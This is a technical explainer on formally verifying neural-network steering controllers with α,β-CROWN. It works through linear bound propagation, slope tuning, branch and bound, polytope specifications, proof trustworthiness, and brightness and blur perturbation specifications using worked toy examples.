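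Loose inner limits can cost a proof. Suppose a cheap method places y between −2 and 1, when its actual range is −1.5 to 0.5. The upper line for r₂ becomes (y + 2)/3, and the lower bound on H becomes

H ≥ 0.1 + (0.2α₁ − 0.2/3) z

The best slope, α₁ = 1/3, now gives 0.10 instead of 0.15. Since α,β-CROWN proves strict inequalities, it could no longer confirm that H stays above 0.1.

### Why not use intervals throughout

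Interval arithmetic is simpler because it passes a range through each operation and never needs a slope. For the small network, r₁ lies between 0 and 1 and r₂ between 0 and 0.5, so H lies between 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The upper limit combines r₁ = 1 with r₂ = 0, which can't happen because r₁ equals 1 only at z = 1, where r₂ is 0.5.

Intervals lose the fact that both units depend on the same z. A linear bound keeps it, and this matters most where terms cancel. For codes between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, and the backward pass finds

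H = 0.2 + 0.2z − 0.2(z − 0.5) = 0.3

exactly. Intervals give 0.2 to 0.4 over the same codes. In the full H, thousands of pixels depend on the same eight numbers, so there are far more such relations to lose.

Linear bounds can also be looser than interval bounds, as they are over the whole range from −1 to 1, where CROWN's area rule sets α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
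| Intervals | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| CROWN with the area rule | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| CROWN with the best slopes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| True range of H | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The area rule sets each unit's slope without accounting for how the rest of the network uses that unit's output. A slope of 0 for r₁ would have matched the intervals' lower limit of 0.10. In any ReLU network, the backward pass gives bounds at least as tight as the intervals' if α = 0 at every unstable unit and the inner limits are at least as tight as the intervals'. A search over slopes that starts from α = 0 and keeps the best result can therefore only match or improve on the intervals' bounds.

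Xu and colleagues compared the approaches on networks that classify sentences as positive or negative. They measured the percentage of test sentences for which a verifier could prove that the network answers correctly even if someone replaces one word with a synonym. On a Transformer with 82.0% accuracy on unaltered sentences, intervals verified 0.6% of sentences, while linear bounds computed with a forward pass and then a backward pass verified 65.0%. On a recurrent network with 84.9% accuracy, intervals verified 0.6% and the linear bounds verified none. The benefit of linear bounds therefore depends heavily on the network, and good results on one architecture are weak evidence that they will work well on a decoder joined to a steering network.

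### Tuning the slopes

Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier is free to search for the best one. Write U(z, α) and L(z, α) for the linear upper and lower bounds that the backward pass produces, with α now standing for the slopes of all unstable units. The search solves

upper limit = min over α of max over z of U(z, α)

lower limit = max over α of min over z of L(z, α)

with each slope between 0 and 1. The inner problem is the closed-form step over a box. For the outer one, Xu and colleagues use projected gradient descent. They compute how the limit changes with each slope, move all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens it, and return any slope that has left the range to the nearest end.

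In the small network, the upper limit is 0.4 − 0.1α₂ for α₂ up to 0.5, and 0.2 + 0.3α₂ beyond that. Starting from α₂ = 0 with a step size of 1, each step raises the slope α₂ by 0.1, and after five steps the limit has fallen from 0.40 to 0.35. The limit is valid after every step, so the search can stop at any point. Three steps would have been enough to prove H < 0.375.

The search can't lower the bound on H below 0.35. At z = 0.5, the triangle for r₁ allows any value up to 0.75, although the real unit outputs 0.5, and the triangle for r₂ allows 0. These values give 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. A linear-programming solver, which uses the full triangles, would return the same number. This agrees with an earlier theoretical result, cited by Xu and colleagues, that the best slopes and the linear program give equal bounds when the limits on the inner units are held fixed. Further tuning of the slopes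 therefore can't decide the requirement H ≤ 0.32, although it is true.

In deeper networks, tuned slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program. The linear program has to fix l and u for every unit before it starts, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Gradient descent can change them as it runs, because the limits on later units come from backward passes with their own slopes. Adjusting the slopes in early layers can narrow l and u in later layers, which shrinks the triangles there and tightens the final bound. Xu and colleagues show an example in which the linear program is much tighter than bound propagation with slopes chosen by a quick rule, but bound propagation overtakes it after a short period of tuning. Rebuilding the linear program with the improved inner limits makes it slightly tighter than bound propagation again, but they say that solving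 it takes ten to a hundred times as long as tuning on a graphics processor. The small network can't show this effect, because it has only one layer of ReLUs and the limits on their inputs are already exact.

The bounds can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights as well as the slopes, so a designer can train a controller to have tight bounds. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated quadrotor, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. SEVIN instead verifies controllers after ordinary training.

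### Passing H and a specification to the tool

Parameshwaran and Wang wrote their specifications as VNN-LIB files. The interface that Li and colleagues describe lets a user state everything in Python. A sketch for φ₅ could look like this, with `low` and `high` as lists of eight limits on the code:

```
class Composed(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, decoder, controller):
        super().__init__()
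        self.decoder = decoder
        self.controller = controller

    def forward(self, z):
        return self.controller(self.decoder(z))

z = input_vars(8)
steer = output_vars(1)
H = Composed(decoder, controller).eval()
solver = ABCrownSolver(H, z, steer)

spec = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=z,
    input_constraints=(z >= low) & (z <= high),
    output_vars=steer,
    output_constraints=(steer[0] > 0.1) & (steer[0] < 0.4))

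result = solver.verify(constraints=spec)
print(result.status)
```

The class joins the decoder to the controller, and `eval()` switches off dropout. The tool then builds the computation graph itself. The model must return a single tensor (an array of numbers), and its inputs need an extra leading dimension so the solver can process many boxes at once.

The output constraint in this interface states the requirement, so copying the violation from a VNN-LIB file would ask the tool to prove that the controller always steers wrongly. The constraint must also use strict inequalities, so the tool proves slightly more than φ₅ requires. The tool returns a status of "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", which the SEVIN paper reduces to two outcomes.

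The solver handles the two sides of the band as separate conditions. For the small network, these are H − 0.1 > 0, whose left side has a guaranteed lower bound of 0.05, and 0.32 − H > 0, whose left side has a guaranteed lower bound of −0.03. Only the second condition remains unproven after the backward pass.

A polytope needs more outputs. The model would return the steering value together with one number for each face, positive when the code lies beyond that face. The specification then accepts a code if any face value is positive or the steering is in the band. Junnarkar and colleagues write such conditions into the graph by hand, using

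max(p, q) = ½ (p + q + ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p))

but each ReLU that this adds may need a relaxation and can loosen the bound. The tool's own treatment of "or" avoids these units by computing a bound for every alternative in parallel and accepting a box when one of them is positive throughout.

For SEVIN, the solver's `compute_bounds` function would be more informative than `verify`. It takes the same box and returns guaranteed limits on the steering value. For φ₅, for instance, limits of 0.12 and 0.37 would allow an ε of 0.02 in Assumption 1. On request, the function also returns the linear bounds, whose coefficients show how strongly each code number affects the limits.

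By default, the solver refines its bounds by branch and bound for up to 360 seconds. Setting `bab/max_iterations` to 1 turns the refinement off and returns the plain CROWN bound, which shows how much of a result came from the backward pass alone.

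## How α,β-CROWN settles what the first bounds leave open

For the small network H(z) = 0.2 + 0.2·ReLU(z) − 0.2·ReLU(z − 0.5), tuned slopes give an upper bound of 0.35, which is too high to prove H ≤ 0.32. α,β-CROWN can settle such a case by finding an input that breaks the requirement, or by splitting the problem into parts with tighter bounds. Li and colleagues describe the usual order of these steps for control problems.

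1. Search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the property is violated.
2. Compute bounds once over the whole region. If they meet the requirement, the property holds.
3. Divide the region, bound each part, and keep dividing the parts that still lack a proof. This continues until every part has a proof, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out and the case stays undecided.

Users can change this order. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* applies the developers' settings for ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. Those settings skip the single bounding pass and run the counterexample search later.

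### Searching for a counterexample

The search uses projected gradient descent. It starts from a point in the box and takes small steps that reduce the margin, which is the amount by which the requirement is met. If a step leaves the box, the search moves back to the nearest point inside. A point with a negative margin is a counterexample.

The requirement H ≤ 0.28 is false for the small network. If the search starts at z = 0.1 with a step size of 1, it moves to 0.3 and then to 0.5, because H rises with a slope of 0.2. At z = 0.5, H is 0.3, which violates the requirement. If the search starts at z = −0.5, it never moves, because H is flat for negative z. The tool therefore tries many starting points, and the ACAS Xu settings allow 10,000 restarts. A failed search still doesn't prove that the requirement holds.

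A counterexample for SEVIN's composed network is a code of eight numbers, which the decoder can turn into an image. A person can then look at the image and judge whether the controller steers wrongly on a believable road or whether the specification requires the wrong action for that image.

### Splitting the input box

Halving the small network's box at z = 0 is enough to prove H ≤ 0.32. From −1 to 0, both ReLUs output zero and H is exactly 0.2. From 0 to 1, the unit r₁ = ReLU(z) passes its input through, so only r₂ = ReLU(y), with y = z − 0.5, still needs a relaxation. With a lower slope of α₂ = 1, the backward pass gives

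H ≤ 0.2 + 0.2z − 0.2(z − 0.5) = 0.3

The upper limits on the two halves are 0.2 and 0.3, so H stays below 0.32 over the whole box.

Branch and bound repeats this step as necessary. The tool keeps a list of unproven boxes, computes bounds for a batch of them in parallel, removes those that pass and halves the rest. The property is proved once the list is empty. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The tool also searches the smaller boxes for counterexamples, which may be easier to find there.

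The simplest rule is to halve the longest side of a box. Another rule also takes into account how strongly each input affects the bound, and halves the side with the largest value of

|aᵢ| (uᵢ − ℓᵢ)

where aᵢ is the coefficient of input i in the linear lower bound, and ℓᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of its range. Suppose the lower bound is 0.02z₁ − 0.05z₂ + 0.2, and the sides have lengths 2 and 1. The values are 0.04 and 0.05, so this rule halves the range of z₂ although it is shorter. Li and colleagues say that they often prefer this rule, but that it doesn't always help.

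Input splitting suits a code of eight numbers better than an image of 5,120 pixels. Halving every range in the code once gives 2⁸ = 256 boxes, and halving each again gives 65,536. Halving every pixel's range once would give 2⁵¹²⁰ boxes. Halving only a few pixels' ranges barely helps, because the other pixels keep their full ranges. But a code number can affect the whole decoded image, so halving its range can tighten the limits on units throughout H.

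The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and the developers' settings for them turn on input splitting. The SEVIN paper doesn't say which kind of splitting its runs used. Nearly all its proofs took less than a second, which suggests they needed few splits.

### Splitting neurons, and what β adds

For networks that read raw pixels, it usually makes more sense to split on the state of a ReLU. In one branch the unit's input is constrained to be at least zero, so the unit passes it through, and in the other it is constrained to be at most zero, so the unit outputs zero. The unit is linear in both branches, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The number of possible splits depends on the number of unstable units, not the number of pixels. Neuron splitting is less attractive for H because the decoder adds many hidden units to those in the controller.

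Each neuron split adds a condition that the bound should use. Suppose the verifier splits r₁ and takes the branch z ≥ 0, where r₁ = z. If r₂ keeps the upper line it had over the unsplit box, the lower bound is

H ≥ 0.2 + 0.2z − 0.2(0.25y + 0.375) = 0.15 + 0.15z

The last step of the backward pass looks for the minimum over the whole box from −1 to 1, and finds 0 at z = −1. But z = −1 isn't in this branch. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) corrects this by subtracting βz, where β is any number that is at least zero. Since z ≥ 0 on this branch, the subtraction can only lower the bound, which therefore remains valid:

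H ≥ 0.15 + (0.15 − β)z

Its minimum over the box is 0.15 − |0.15 − β|. With β = 0.15, the guaranteed limit rises from 0 to 0.15.

With a single input, the verifier could shorten the box to run from 0 to 1. With many inputs, a condition on a hidden unit generally cuts across the box at an angle, or along a bent surface if the unit lies deep in the network, so no smaller box exactly matches the region that satisfies the condition. The verifier instead adds the β term at the split unit, and the backward pass carries it to the inputs. Gradient-based tuning then adjusts every β along with the slopes. A linear-programming solver could use the same conditions, but on robustness benchmarks *Beta-CROWN* was nearly a thousand times faster than branch and bound with such a solver.

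Which unit the verifier splits also matters. If it splits r₂ instead, the branches meet at z = 0.5. If it also keeps the old limits on r₁, the upper bound on H is 0.3 + 0.1z for z ≤ 0.5 and 0.4 − 0.1z for z ≥ 0.5. Both reach 0.35 at z = 0.5, so even the best β can't prove H ≤ 0.32 on either branch. Recomputing the limits on r₁ for each branch lowers the upper limit on H to 0.3 on both.

*CLIP-and-Verify* describes a way to use such information with little computation. The method shrinks the input region and tightens the limits on inner units, using linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. According to slides from the α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify*, verifiers otherwise discard the final linear bound whenever it fails to prove the property.

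A failed bound can still prove the requirement for part of the box. For the small network, the bound H ≤ 0.3 + 0.1z is too loose at z = 1, but it proves H < 0.32 for every z below 0.2. For the remaining codes, from 0.2 to 1, r₁ = z exactly, and another bounding pass gives H ≤ 0.3, so the proof needs no split.

The team added this method to α,β-CROWN in 2025. According to the tool's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the method can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of certain controlled systems.

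### When branch and bound must finish

Neuron splitting is complete for a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Each unstable unit has two states, so n unstable units have at most 2ⁿ combinations of states. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and needs no relaxation, so the splitting must end.

MathWorks states that β-CROWN is complete only when all of a network's nonlinear parts are piecewise linear. H doesn't meet this condition because the decoder in SEVIN ends in 5,120 sigmoids. Splitting a sigmoid's input range in half typically reduces the gap between its bounding lines to about a quarter of its size, but no number of splits reduces it to zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduced GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to functions like the sigmoid and is now part of α,β-CROWN.

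Given enough time, and ignoring rounding, the tool can still prove a requirement that H meets with some margin, because the gaps eventually become smaller than the margin. A proof is not guaranteed if H reaches the limit exactly. Small margins can also take a lot of computation, because halving all eight code ranges reduces the gaps to about a quarter of their size but can multiply the number of boxes by 256. The increase is often smaller because the verifier only has to divide the boxes that lack a proof.

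An undecided run is also useful. *Beta-CROWN* notes that stopping early still leaves a valid lower bound, the lowest of the bounds on all the parts. For the performance specification φ₅, which requires steering values from 0.1 to 0.4, a run might stop after proving that the value never falls below 0.09. An engineer could do more with that number than with the result UNSAT alone.

### Passing a polytope to a tool that takes boxes

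α,β-CROWN checks conditions over boxes, and Parameshwaran and Wang don't say how they passed their polytopes to it, so it isn't clear exactly which codes their proofs cover.

The easiest solution is a bounding box, which takes the smallest and largest value of each code number over the polytope. This is sound, but a specification that holds over the polytope can fail over the box. Suppose that two code numbers never differ by more than 0.2 in the right-bend group, and that

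H = 0.2 + 0.3(z₁ − z₂)

The steering values for that group then run from 0.14 to 0.26 and satisfy φ₅. But if each code number ranges from −1 to 1, the box includes z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, where H is −0.4. The verifier correctly reports a violation over the box, but the violation occurs at a code far outside the polytope.

Rotating the box to follow the direction in which the codes vary can remove much of this excess. A linear layer in front of the decoder can perform the rotation. The network still has eight inputs, and a linear layer adds no relaxation error.

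One can check the exact polytope by keeping a box as the input set and requiring that every code either lies outside the polytope or has an acceptable steering value. LinearizeNN, a benchmark from the 2025 competition, shows how to build such a requirement into the network. It uses the runway-image generator and aircraft controller from Katz and colleagues, with four inputs. Its requirement compares the controller's output with a linear function of the inputs, a comparison that the competition's file format couldn't express at the time. The benchmark therefore adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer. The same design could compute how far a code lies beyond each face of a SEVIN polytope.

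The difficulty is the number of faces. For 1,000 points in eight dimensions, the largest possible number is

(1000 / 996) × C(996, 4) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰

where C(996, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from 996. Each face needs eight coefficients and an offset, so storing them all as 32-bit numbers would take about 1.5 terabytes. The graphics card that Parameshwaran and Wang used for verification has 24 gigabytes of memory. Randomly scattered codes would produce far fewer faces than this worst case. But if all 1,000 codes are corners and no face has more than eight of them, the hull still has at least 6,946 faces.

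A proof can leave out some of the polytope's faces, because removing them only enlarges the region, and a result for the larger region still covers the polytope. One could choose 100 directions, find how far the codes extend in each, and add SEVIN's margin of 0.05. The resulting inequalities enclose the enlarged hull, including its rounded corners, and computing them doesn't require Quickhull. More directions would give a closer fit.

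Even a short list of faces can make branch and bound slow. A box entirely beyond one face passes immediately, but a box that crosses a face may contain unacceptable codes just outside the polytope. The verifier has to keep splitting such boxes until they closely follow the face. With ten boxes along each axis, covering a seven-dimensional surface can take around ten million boxes.

The inputs could also be the weights that define a convex hull. For a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, every point has the form

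z = (1 − s)v₁ + s[(1 − t)v₂ + tv₃],  0 ≤ s, t ≤ 1

The inputs s and t range over a square, which a box-based verifier accepts, and their values produce exactly the points of the triangle. Extending this to 1,000 corners takes 999 inputs, which loses most of the benefit of an eight-number code. The verifier must also relax the products of inputs. This approach is therefore practical only for polytopes with few corners.

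Newer versions of the software have some of the parts needed to support polytopes. Clip-and-Verify already uses linear constraints to shrink a region, although in the team's slides the region starts as a box and the constraints come from the verifier's own bounds. The release notes for Verified Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* also list INVPROP, added in March 2024, which uses constraints on a network's output to tighten its bounds. A polytope's faces are also linear constraints, so supporting polytopes looks feasible, but Li and colleagues still say in their 2026 tutorial that the verifier supports only boxes.

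If Parameshwaran and Wang used bounding boxes, their successful proofs cover more codes than they claim, but some of their UNSAT results could come from codes outside the polytopes. The boxes would also have to be disjoint for each pair of neighbouring specifications that the tool proved. This is a much stricter condition than having disjoint polytopes, because two boxes are disjoint only if their ranges for at least one code number don't overlap. Publishing the VNN-LIB files would show whether they used bounding boxes.

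### How far to trust a proof

α,β-CROWN finished first in the 2025 competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. This is good evidence that it solves many kinds of problem, but weaker evidence that its proofs are correct. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide an input, which the organisers run through a standard program, onnxruntime. A tool that wrongly reports that a property holds therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

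The rules are loose enough to allow SobolBox, which came seventh in 2025. It samples inputs, uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound.

Some benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal a false proof. For a set of Transformer-based image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every case in which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. The team warns that the remaining cases may not reveal soundness problems. SoundnessBench, which was part of the competition's regular track in 2025, tests for false proofs using networks that contain hidden counterexamples.

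A user can run a similar test on a particular controller by adding a narrow fault to H at a chosen code p:

H′(z) = H(z) − ReLU(1 − Σᵢ |zᵢ − pᵢ| / 0.01)

This changes the output only very close to p, where it lowers the steering value by up to 1. Gradient descent will rarely find the fault, because the change has zero slope everywhere else. If H satisfies φ₅, then H′ violates it at p, so the verifier should return "violated" or "undecided". If it returns "holds", either it has a bug or the input region leaves out p. Repeating the test at several corners of the polytope would also check whether the user encoded the region correctly.

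Rounding is a separate source of error. Each step of a 32-bit calculation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Over a sum of 5,120 terms, the worst-case error is about 0.0003 times the sum of their absolute values, though the errors usually cancel to leave a much smaller total. A guaranteed lower limit on H of 0.00001 could therefore be above zero only because of rounding, while a limit of 0.01 is much safer. It makes sense to check the numerical bounds and rerun close cases in 64-bit arithmetic, which α,β-CROWN supports. PyRAT's developers say their tool remains sound under floating-point arithmetic, but α,β-CROWN's entry in the competition report contains no such claim.

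A network's output can also depend on the program that runs it. In 2025, some tools reported counterexamples whose outputs were missing or differed from those of onnxruntime. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. A car's processor may add numbers in a different order from the verifier and get a slightly different steering value.

Unlike a counterexample, a proof that a property holds is not easy to check independently. The verifier could make its proofs checkable by saving a certificate listing the final boxes, the limits on inner units, and the values of α and β. A small separate program could then check that the boxes cover the whole region and recompute their bounds with safe rounding. For the small network, the certificate would need little more than the boxes from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 and the slope α₂ = 1. The program wouldn't need to check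 how well α and β were tuned, since any slope from 0 to 1 and any β of at least zero gives a valid bound. It would catch more serious errors, such as a missing box or a wrong relaxation.

Certificates would be most useful when a network is part of a larger proof. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. It uses Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that in its model the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. The proof depends on the network never choosing a dose large enough to push the current concentration past the limit. Marabou, a different verifier from α,β-CROWN, checks that property, and Rocq accepts the result as an axiom without checking it. If Marabou is wrong, the full proof can be wrong even though Rocq has checked every other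 step. A driving proof that used α,β-CROWN's results in the same way would have the same weakness.

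## Specifying brightness changes, blur and other image perturbations

A car has to steer correctly when its camera images are darker, brighter or blurrier than those in the clean dataset, and a specification must define which altered images it covers. SEVIN defines them by retraining its autoencoder on altered images. Other researchers make the alteration's strength an input of the network, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

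### Augmented latent polytopes

To test brightness changes, Parameshwaran and Wang make one copy of each recorded frame, alter its brightness by a random amount, and keep the original steering label. They train a new autoencoder on the clean and altered frames together, build new polytopes in its latent space, and check the same five specifications. They do the same for vertical motion blur, and test each kind of alteration at three levels.

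| Level | Brightness, relative to the original | Blur kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% to 120% | 1 or 2 pixels |
| 2 | 60% to 140% | 3 or 4 pixels |
| 3 | 50% to 150% | 5 or 6 pixels |

A vertical blur kernel of k pixels replaces each pixel with the average of k neighbouring pixels in the same column, so a kernel of 1 leaves the image unchanged. If level 1 uses its two kernels equally often, half of its "blurred" copies are identical to the originals, and three quarters of the combined dataset is clean.

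The brightness ranges are nested, but the blur ranges aren't, so a test with kernels of 5 and 6 pixels includes no images blurred with kernels of 3 or 4 pixels. Even for brightness, a proof for a wide range doesn't imply one for a narrower range, because each dataset has its own autoencoder and polytopes.

Keeping the steering label makes sense for these alterations, since a dim picture of a right bend still shows a right bend. It can fail when the change is extreme. If the road has a brightness of 0.7 and the lane line 0.9, raising the brightness to 150% pushes both to the maximum of 1, and the line disappears. Parameshwaran and Wang also list rotations and translations as possible alterations but test neither. Keeping the label would be less reliable for those. For example, shifting the picture sideways makes the car look off-centre, and a good driver would steer back.

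### What a proof over an augmented polytope covers

Write D̄ for the new decoder and C̄ for a new polytope whose steering range is A. A successful check proves that

F(D̄(z)) ∈ A for every z in C̄

At brightness level 1, an engineer would probably like to know something else, namely that

F((1 + δ)x) ∈ A for every frame x in the group and every δ from −0.2 to 0.2

The brightness change δ affects only the training images and doesn't appear in the first statement. Nothing guarantees that C̄ contains the code of a particular frame at 83% brightness, or that the decoder reproduces that frame at the right brightness.

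Hanspal and Lomuscio warn in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (CVPR 2023) that if a decoder fails to reproduce some variation, verification may wrongly suggest that the network is insensitive to it. For example, if the decoder rendered every road at average brightness, the controller could pass the robustness check even though the verification never covered a dark image.

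The training loss strongly encourages the autoencoder to learn brightness. If a frame has a uniform brightness of 0.5 and the decoder misses a 20% change, every pixel is wrong by 0.1 and the mean squared error is 0.01. That is more than twice the error of about 0.004 from erasing a lane line. Because the code has only eight numbers, learning brightness may leave less room for encoding the lane lines. The loss penalizes missed blur less, because blur mainly changes pixels near edges.

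Parameshwaran and Wang show a t-SNE plot in which clean and blurred frames are easy to tell apart, so the codes contain information about blur. The plot doesn't show whether the decoder reproduces the right amount of blur. The separation is also a problem for the polytopes, because a hull that includes both kinds of frame also includes blends of their codes. At blur level 3, the training set contains only clean frames and frames blurred by 5 or 6 pixels, so the decoder has no examples of what those blends should look like.

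One could measure coverage by varying the brightness of validation frames from 80% to 120% in steps of 5 percentage points and counting how many codes fall inside C̄. To test the decoder, one could compare the brightness of each input with that of its reconstruction.

A failed check is also hard to interpret. The autoencoder and the polytopes have changed along with the images, so any of them could explain why a specification that held on clean images no longer holds. A useful control would be to encode only the clean frames with the new encoder, build a polytope from their codes and rerun the check. If the specification fails there too, the altered images may not be the cause.

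### Brightness as an input

A brightness change has a simple formula, so a verifier can work with it directly. Take one recorded frame x with pixels between 0 and 1, and let

x′ᵢ = min(1, (1 + δ)xᵢ)

for every pixel i. The frame is fixed, so its pixels are constants and δ is the only variable. Before clipping, each pixel is a linear function of δ, with slope xᵢ and constant term xᵢ. A linear layer with one input and 5,120 outputs can compute all of them. The clipping needs one ReLU per pixel:

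min(1, t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t)

No lower clipping is needed, because 1 + δ is positive at all of SEVIN's levels. Putting these layers in front of the controller gives a network whose only input is δ, and the verifier checks it over an interval such as −0.2 ≤ δ ≤ 0.2. In that range, only pixels brighter than 0.83 can reach the upper limit, so the clipping units for all other pixels are stable and add no relaxation error. For a range of ±50%, the threshold is 0.67.

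A toy controller with two pixels shows why it helps to keep δ as an input. Let x₁ = 0.9 be a pixel on the lane line and x₂ = 0.4 one on the road, and let

F(x) = 0.5(x₁ − x₂)

At normal brightness, F outputs 0.25. As δ increases from −0.5 to 0.5, the output rises from 0.125 to 0.278, until the lane-line pixel reaches the limit, and then falls to 0.2. The performance specification φ₅, which requires an output from 0.1 to 0.4, holds throughout this range.

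If the verifier is given only a range for each pixel, 0.45 to 1 for the line and 0.2 to 0.6 for the road, it must check images in which the line is darker than the road, even though no change in overall brightness can produce them.

| Input set | Smallest output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| One brightness change, −50% to +50% | 0.125 | 0.278 |
| Each pixel anywhere in its own range | −0.075 | 0.400 |
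| Norm ball large enough to contain the changes, radius 0.45 | −0.200 | 0.500 |

The specification holds for every brightness change but fails on the last two sets, because they include images for which this controller steers the wrong way.

With a single input, branch and bound is also cheap, since halving the interval ten times everywhere gives only 1,024 pieces.

A successful check covers the recorded frame at every brightness in the interval. It doesn't use a decoder, so the result doesn't depend on reconstruction error. But the verifier has to repeat the check for each frame. The check also covers only changes that follow the formula, which excludes headlights that brighten part of a scene, glare from low sun, and the extra noise that dark images usually contain. Rounding to 256 grey levels can also move a pixel by about 0.002, which requires a small extra allowance for every pixel.

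*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) instead describes the altered images as a convex hull. Its network detects 23 points on a parked aircraft, and a second algorithm uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. For a change of up to ±1%, the input set is the convex hull of the original image and copies scaled to 99% and 101%. The paper calls this scaling "contrast" and uses "brightness" for adding the same number of grey levels to every pixel, so SEVIN's brightness levels correspond to its contrast test.

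The hull can miss some images when pixels clip. In the two-pixel example, the copies at 50%, 100% and 150% are (0.45, 0.2), (0.9, 0.4) and (1, 0.6). The image at 120% is (1, 0.48), which is outside the hull because the hull's only point with a first pixel of 1 is (1, 0.6). The error is tiny for the changes Luo and Liu test, which are at most 1% or two grey levels, but it would matter at ±50%. The ReLU formula avoids this error.

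Luo and Liu's results also show that a proof can still be hard when the family of images is small. For scaling by up to ±1%, the method certified 199 of 200 images at the loosest error tolerance, taking 48 seconds on average. With a tolerance one tenth as large, it certified 8 of 97 images, although random sampling found no violation for 82 of the 97. They attribute the gap to loose bounds on the network's output.

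### Blur through a parameterised kernel

Checking recorded frames against blur with whole-number kernel sizes doesn't require a verifier. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that square averaging kernels have a finite number of possible sizes, because each size is a whole number and can't exceed the image. SEVIN has only six vertical kernels, so running the controller on all six versions of a frame covers every possible blur of that frame. Checking 10,000 frames would take 60,000 ordinary runs of the network.

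Real motion blur varies continuously with exposure time and camera movement. Brückner and Lomuscio's *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (AAAI 2025) models this by making the kernel a linear function of the blur's strength. It does so for camera shake, box blur (a plain average over a square) and sharpening.

The simplest version of the idea blends two kernels. Let B be a fixed blur kernel, write B∗x for the blurred image, and let the strength s run from 0 to 1:

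x′(s) = (1 − s)x + s(B∗x) = x + s(B∗x − x)

Since x and B∗x are known images, each pixel is a linear function of s, so the verifier again needs only a linear layer with one input in front of the controller. An average of values between 0 and 1 stays in that range, so there is no clipping either.

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and its neighbours above and below are at 0.4, a three-pixel average lowers it to 0.57. At s = 0.5, the pixel is halfway to that average, at 0.73. The proof covers every value between 0.9 and 0.57, with the same s applied to all the other pixels.

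Brückner and Lomuscio also encode the perturbation as a linear layer in front of the network, and they split the input range when the bounds are too loose. They report proofs on several standard benchmarks where the baseline method could certify nothing. To their knowledge, their method is the first to verify robustness against camera shake.

A proof for the five-pixel kernel at every strength doesn't cover the three-pixel blur, however, because reducing a blur's strength doesn't shorten it. At s = 0.5, a five-pixel average gives the central pixel a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each, while a three-pixel average gives three pixels a weight of one third each. Allowing any weighted average of the six versions of a frame would cover all of SEVIN's kernels, but would take five inputs instead of one.

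Some blur models use operations outside the standard set that verifiers support. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study on a wildfire detector, replaces one such model, from a manufacturer, with a small network trained to imitate it from four parameters. The researchers placed this network in front of the detector, together with a fixed step that inserts its output into a background image. They consider the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. The network is much easier to test than SEVIN's decoder because it has only four inputs and the manufacturer's model gives the right answer for each setting.

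### Changes that have no formula

No short formula turns a photograph of a face into a side view of the same face. For changes like this, Hanspal and Lomuscio also use a latent variable model, such as an autoencoder, which represents images by codes, but they do not include the decoder in the proof.

They divide the network under test into its early layers P and its remaining layers T, so that its output is N(x) = T(P(x)). After the early layers they add an encoding head h, a small invertible network that turns the features P(x) into a code:

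e(x) = h(P(x))

Because h is invertible, the features can be recovered exactly from the code, and

N(x) = T(h⁻¹(e(x)))

The verifier checks whether T(h⁻¹(z)) satisfies the property for every code z in a set Z. If it does, the property holds for every real image whose code lies in Z, and no allowance for reconstruction error is needed. Images that share a code, even very different ones, have identical features and so get the same output. This guarantee doesn't hold for SEVIN, which uses a separate encoder, because the controller may give different actions for two frames with the same code. Hanspal and Lomuscio use a decoder only to train the model and to turn counterexamples into pictures.

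The input sets are of three kinds. A segment joins the codes of two images, such as one of a head facing left and one of a head facing right. An axis set varies one number in the code that training has tied to an attribute, such as an object's angle. A region is a box around the code of one image.

The published formula for a segment between two latent codes gives the blending factor a separate value for each latent dimension. Taken literally, this describes the whole box with the two codes at opposite corners, not just the segment between them. Hardly any real images other than the two endpoints would have codes exactly on a true segment.

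The largest comparison uses networks that classify faces by gender, with 100 segment checks for each setup. Hanspal and Lomuscio test an alternative that passes codes through a decoder and then through the whole network, as SEVIN does. Both methods use the VeriNet verifier.

| Network under test | Setup | Proved, out of 100 | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 ReLUs, 64×64 images | Small decoder | 61 | 6.8 s |
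| | Deeper decoder | 64 | 22.3 s |
| | ResNet18-sized decoder | 0 | none proved |
| | Encoding head, four versions | 88 to 99 | 0.4 to 2.7 s |
| 72,000 ReLUs, 128×128 images | Small decoder | 59 | 32.8 s |
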